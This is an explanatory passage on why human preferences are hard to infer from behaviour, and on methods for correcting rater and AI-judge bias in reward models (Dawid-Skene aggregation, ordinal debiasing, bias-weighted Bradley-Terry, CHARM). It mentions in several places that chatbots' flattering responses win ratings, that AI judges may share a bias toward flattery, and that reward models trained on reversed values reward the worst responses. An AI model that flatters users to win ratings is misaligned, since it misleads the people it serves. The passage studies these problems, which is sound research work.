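4. The combination that people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones.

A one-line proof shows that any values can fit the behavior. Whatever values the observer proposes can be paired with a planner that ignores them and just reproduces the behavior.

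The absurd combinations are easy to describe for a rater. The rater might want nothing and simply click this way, want to click exactly as they do and always succeed, or want to do anything else and always fail. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation of the clicks must be enough to reproduce them, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the clicks. Each absurd explanation is that description plus a short phrase, in any programming language that can briefly express operations such as reversing a sign.

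A reward model's predicted probabilities also stay the same if we multiply every score by −1 and assume that raters tend to choose the response with the lower score. This change adds only two minus signs, so it hardly lengthens the model's description.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the last step but don't prove it. A reasonable account of a person would have to specify the size of every bias in every situation. An irrelevant number, for example, seems to shift what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. People from different cultures also explain the same behavior differently, so an account contains information about whoever wrote it as well as about the person it describes. And philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method without finding one.

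These arguments show that the reasonable account is complex, but not that it is more complex than the alternatives. A program that computes the first million digits of pi also contains the rule for later digits, yet it is far shorter than a list of those million digits. If people have something like goals and flawed ways of pursuing them, the shortest description of their behavior might include both. Similar arguments would suggest that simplicity can't separate the laws of physics from the initial state of the universe, which many physicists would find hard to accept.

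The objection doesn't affect the result about opposites. That result alone would be serious for a developer, because training on reversed values would reward the worst responses. Assuming that raters are right more often than wrong removes this particular ambiguity, but the assumption comes from outside the data and may be false for flattering responses.

A simulation produced one of the absurd explanations. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) simulated agents that moved around small grids to collect rewards, some of them with biases such as short-sightedness. They then used a neural network to infer both the rewards and how the agents planned from the agents' moves. The table shows the results for an unbiased agent.

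| Starting point for the planner | Moves predicted correctly on new grids | Share of the maximum reward earned using the inferred rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to plan sensibly | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Untrained | 72.4% | 2.6% |

The version that predicted behavior better learned almost nothing about the agent's rewards. It scored 2.6% for all twelve kinds of agent, which suggests that the planner had learned to reproduce the agent's moves without using the rewards.

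### What people assume about each other

People judge one another's goals and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share *normative assumptions* (beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as sensible behavior) that they can't have learned from behavior alone.

They give the example of Alice, who calls Bob's bet in poker with a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. She may want to win his money and think the odds favor her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and take his confidence as a sign that he holds those cards. These goals are opposites, but both explain the call. A friend could tell which one she has by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but only by assuming that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

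A developer may not need many such assumptions. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which people label a few examples of biases and preferences for an algorithm. The algorithm learns enough from them to make sense of psychology papers and fiction, and learns the rest from those. In the pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too entangled for this to work. The algorithm handles the labeled examples correctly but makes large mistakes elsewhere, and a more intelligent algorithm would do no better. The paper doesn't test either scenario.

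### What the judgment is supposed to match

Whether a judgment can be biased depends on what it is meant to match. Sometimes that is a fact nobody has observed. For example, when a rater compares two answers about treating a rash, one treatment might work better even if nobody ever tests them against each other. Bias then has its usual meaning, and the treatments' outcomes could in principle reveal it.

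In other cases the standard is what the rater would endorse on reflection. Someone shows a chatbot a business plan and prefers the reply that praises it. A week later, after rereading both replies, the same person may wish they had chosen the critical one. The bias is the difference between the initial choice and the considered judgment. But the considered judgment depends on how the person reaches it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people assessed their own values differently when the questions came in a different order, and another study in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. A developer who adopts reflection as the standard therefore has to choose a procedure for it, and different procedures may lead to different judgments.

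Judgments of taste may have no correct answer. If a rater likes poems that rhyme, a developer who "corrects" this only replaces the rater's taste with their own. Armstrong suggests that even anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence a later estimate, is formally very close to a taste. An arbitrary number and the smell of chocolate can both raise the price someone will pay for a chocolate bar. Most people would call only the first effect a bias, but the payments alone don't distinguish a bias from a taste.

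Raters can still make some errors in matters of taste. They misclick, and their moods vary. A contractor who chooses poems on behalf of users is also predicting what those users will like, and that prediction can be wrong.

A single response often involves all of these standards. In a message that explains a diagnosis, the recommended dose is a matter of fact, the patient might on reflection want less reassurance, and the choice of greeting is mostly taste. Asking raters about these qualities separately would help, because a correction that suits ratings of the dose makes no sense for ratings of the greeting.

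### Agreement among raters

When a fact exists but nobody has observed it, a developer can use agreement among raters instead. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method, developed for patient records, that estimates each observer's error rates when the true answers are unavailable. The method alternates between estimating how likely each answer is to be true, given the current error rates, and re-estimating the error rates, treating those probabilities as correct. An observer who usually agrees with the others gets a low estimated error rate and therefore more influence.

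The standard version assumes that errors are independent once the truth is given. If two raters both miss the better response, it must be a coincidence. Suppose three raters each pick the better response 90% of the time and their errors are independent. Any two of them agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs. If all three are equally accurate and right more often than wrong, the method can work backward from this agreement to their accuracy:

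(1 + √(2 × 0.82 − 1)) / 2 = 90%.

Now suppose that in 40% of pairs the worse response flatters the user. The raters pick the flattering response 90% of the time in those pairs and the better response 90% of the time in the others. They still agree on 82% of pairs, but their accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%.

| | Independent errors | Shared liking for flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between any two raters | 82% | 82% |
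| Estimated accuracy of each rater | 90% | 90% |
| Actual accuracy of each rater | 90% | 58% |
| Estimated chance that a unanimous choice is right | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Actual chance that a unanimous choice is right | 99.9% | 60% |

If the two responses appear in random order, the votes follow exactly the same pattern in both columns, so no analysis of the votes alone can distinguish these raters. Adding more raters who like flattery only increases the method's statistical confidence.

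According to *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), later methods accounted for factors such as raters' expertise and the difficulty of each item but typically kept the independence assumption. The assumption is particularly doubtful for AI judges, which may share training data and prompts. As the title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) indicates, correlated errors can make nine judges worth only two independent ones. By the usual formula, n/(1 + (n − 1)·ρ), this happens when the correlation ρ between the judges' errors is about 0.44.

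Several recent methods model the dependence between judges. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation* estimates it for pairs of judges. *CARE* (2026) includes hidden factors, such as wordiness or formality, that can influence all the judges at once. *JABER* (2026) considers two explanations for agreement, a correct label and a shared bias, and updates the probability of each as new judgments arrive. These methods should be less overconfident. But when every judge favors the same responses, their agreement doesn't show whether the reason is quality or wordiness, so other evidence is still needed. A developer who replaces a trusted sample with several imperfect measurements faces the same difficulty, because they have to assume something about how the measurements' errors are related.

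### Knowing the order of the biases

Sometimes a developer knows which raters are more biased but not how large their biases are. *Debiasing Evaluations That are Biased by Evaluations* (Wang, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2020) uses this kind of knowledge to correct students' ratings of courses. Students with higher grades tend to rate their courses more generously, so the university can rank the students' biases by their grades.

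Ratings of political answers are a similar case, since people tend to favor responses that match their views. Suppose six raters each score one of two answers about a tax. The rater who agrees least with the position in the answer they scored gets rank 1, and the one who agrees most gets rank 6.

| Rank of agreement | Answer scored | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 35 |
| 2 | B | 45 |
| 3 | A | 45 |
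| 4 | B | 65 |
| 5 | A | 65 |
| 6 | A | 75 |

Answer A has the higher average score, 62 to 48. But rater 2 gave B the same score that rater 3 gave A, 45, and rater 3 is at least as biased upward as rater 2. If there is no random error, A therefore can't be better than B. Rater 4 gave B 20 points more than rater 3 gave A and is at least as biased upward as rater 3, so B is at most 20 points better. The order of the biases alone is enough to overturn the ranking by averages and limit B's lead to between 0 and 20 points. More raters with different degrees of agreement would usually narrow this range.

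Real scores also contain random error. Wang and colleagues therefore look for the qualities and biases that minimize

sum of squared random errors + λ × sum of squared biases,

considering only biases in the known order. With λ at zero, the method attributes as much of the variation to bias as the order allows. With a very large λ, it returns the ordinary averages. The method chooses λ by checking which value best predicts scores that it held back.

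In tests with simulated ratings, the method was more accurate than averaging when the bias was large and unevenly distributed across courses, and generally less accurate when there was only random error. One test used grades from a real statistics course with ten sessions, but the ratings were simulated. The results show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but they don't show whether those assumptions hold for real students.

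One assumption is that the biases sum to zero. If every rater added 10 points, this would be false, but both answers would gain equally and the comparison between them wouldn't change. Assuming the wrong order is more dangerous, and Wang and colleagues tell users to validate the order separately. In the tax example, raters may agree with A because A is correct. The method would then count part of A's quality as bias. The order is also unclear for length, since longer responses sometimes deserve their higher scores.

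### Modeling known cognitive biases

Psychologists have described many errors in detail, and a developer could look for signs of them in each label. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this by adding a weight w to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·(rA − rB))).

A weight near zero means that the choice says little about quality. An AI judge estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the weight is

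w = 1 / (1 + exp(−k·(θ − D))),

where θ is the value of D at which the weight is one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With k at 10 and θ at 0.5, a choice with a D of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.8 gets 0.05.

Suppose three raters choose a wrong answer and one chooses the right one. With equal weights, the wrong answer leads by log(3), or 1.1 points. If the AI judge gives the wrong choices a D of 0.8 and the right one a D of 0.2, the right answer leads by 2.6 points. But if all four raters choose the wrong answer, small weights can't put the right one ahead, so the method depends on some raters resisting the bias.

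The tests used two collections of questions designed to provoke such errors. The researchers removed stereotyping from CogBias, which left about 29,000 cases covering 29 biases. BRU has 205 questions covering eight biases, and 21 of them were for testing. The researchers paired each correct or least biased answer with a biased one and simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. They trained a reward model on these labels, used it to train a policy, and measured how often the policy gave the correct answer.

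| Policy | CogBias | BRU |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 42.4% | about 41% |
| Trained with fixed or random weights | about 1.7% | about 9–10% |
| Trained with weights based on D | 67.6% | 49.2% |

Training with fixed or random weights on labels that were wrong 75% of the time produced a policy that was wrong about 98% of the time on CogBias. Weights based on D prevented this. The improvement on BRU over the policy before training was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with 21 questions.

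These tests had known answers, and the method used some of them. Horter and colleagues chose k and θ by checking which values best separated correct from biased answers. They also used 20 labeled examples of each bias to find the biases on which the CogBias judge was usually wrong, and reversed its verdicts on those. A developer without ground truth couldn't do either. The labels were also simulated, so the study doesn't show how often real raters make these errors.

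The results depended heavily on how accurately the AI judge detected each bias. The policy improved by more than 80 percentage points over the one trained with equal weights for the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most 1 point for the four that it detected with less than 55% accuracy. The method therefore shifts the developer's trust from the raters to the judge, which may be as biased toward flattery as they are.

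Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism in letting an AI model overrule what people say they prefer. They defend the method by limiting it to errors that psychologists have long studied. This defense is convincing for errors of logic, such as thinking that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, but less so for a preference for warmth, which breaks no rule of logic.

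### Calibrating to users' votes

Where users' preferences are the standard, votes from a large group of users can replace the missing outcomes. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM*, noticed that reward models overrate the responses of certain AI models compared with the votes on Chatbot Arena. Arena's scores imply a win rate for any two AI models:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's score − model's score)/400)).

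A model that scores 50 points below its opponent should win 43% of comparisons. If a reward model's scores imply that this model wins 80%, the method subtracts the same constant from the scores of all the model's responses, so that its average implied win rate is 43%. The researchers used the shifted scores to relabel pairs of responses to 20,000 prompts, then trained the reward model further on those pairs.

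RM-Bench tests whether reward models notice small differences in content. Training with the shift raised the average score of five reward models on this benchmark by 0.74 points. Training on the same pairs without the shift raised it by only 0.1, so the correction accounts for most of the small gain. Conversation scores rose by 2.5 points on average and math scores by 0.1.

Like any correction toward people's choices, this one keeps the biases in those choices. This is a serious problem when the question is which treatment works, though not when it is which greeting people like.

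### Experts and hindsight

A developer can also replace raters with experts, which assumes that the experts don't share the raters' errors. Experts know more facts, but the studies of judge models found that experts weighted cues no better than novices in comparable tasks. Without outcomes to check judgments against, a developer also has to select experts by their credentials instead of their track record. Expertise may not help at all with matters of taste, since a poetry critic may be worse than an ordinary reader at choosing a verse for a birthday card.

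Hindsight feedback relies on people judging more accurately once they have seen the result. In the shopping experiment described earlier, ratings that took the result of the purchase into account produced a much better chatbot. But knowing the result can also bias judgments. Wang and colleagues cite a study of scientific peer review in which authors were more satisfied with the review when the journal had accepted their paper, but their satisfaction was not associated with the review's quality. A user may likewise give bad advice a high rating because the reckless investment it led to paid off.

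People may also misread the results. Biechy and colleagues analyze *confirmation bias* in a model where a person who already expects an option to succeed tends to see its failures as successes. They prove that, under certain conditions, such a person has some chance of choosing an inferior option forever. Asking this person for a rating later wouldn't help, because they believe the option has never failed.

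An observer can expose this bias by making the option fail many times in a row. An unbiased person gives up on it, while a sufficiently confident person with confirmation bias keeps choosing it. The test can't detect, for example, someone who overlooks some successes but sees every failure correctly, because that person reacts to the failures just as an unbiased person does. In preference data, a developer could similarly plant factual errors in friendly responses and count how often raters still choose them. This creates a small set of pairs with known answers, but it covers only the errors that somebody thought to plant.

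For judgments that depend on reflection, it may help to compare what people do with what they approve of. Sammy Martin suggests this comparison in a comment on Armstrong's post, because a bias that affects only one of them will appear as a difference. For example, people may choose flattery in the moment but disapprove of a chatbot that flatters. The comparison can't reveal a bias that affects both, and someone still has to decide that approval is the better guide.

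### Carrying a correction to tasks that nobody can check

Raters also judge code and math, where their judgments can be checked against outcomes. A developer could measure the raters' bias there and apply the same correction to their judgments of essays and advice.

Shah and colleagues tested a version of this idea with their simulated agents. They first trained a network on 7,000 examples with known rewards, so that it learned how an agent planned. The network then inferred the rewards in 1,000 other examples. Acting on the inferred rewards earned 89.5% of the maximum reward on average. With the same network, the figure was 79.7% under the assumption that agents were rational apart from random errors, and 67.0% under the assumption that they were perfectly rational.

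This is encouraging, but the researchers programmed each simulated agent to have the same bias in every task. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption and expect real people to have different biases in different tasks. Horter and colleagues offer a little evidence from a more realistic setting. A policy trained on BRU with their method correctly answered 44.3% of the anchoring questions they sampled from CogBias, compared with 37.7% for the untrained policy. But BRU also covers anchoring, so this tests only whether the correction carries over to new questions about the same bias.

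A correction transferred from one domain to another, like an outdated one, does harm if the actual bias is less than half the size of the correction. Suppose raters overvalue length by 0.5 points per standard deviation in code but by 0.1 in essays. Subtracting 0.5 points per standard deviation of length from the essay ratings makes the squared error from length 16 times as large. A developer with no outcome data for essays can't measure the bias there.

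The developer can measure the bias in several kinds of checkable tasks, such as code, math and factual questions. If the bias differs greatly between them, there is little reason to expect the average to suit essays. If it is similar in all of them, the average is more likely to apply to essays, especially to their factual claims. It is least likely to apply to their style, because readers may want the extra length that raters like.
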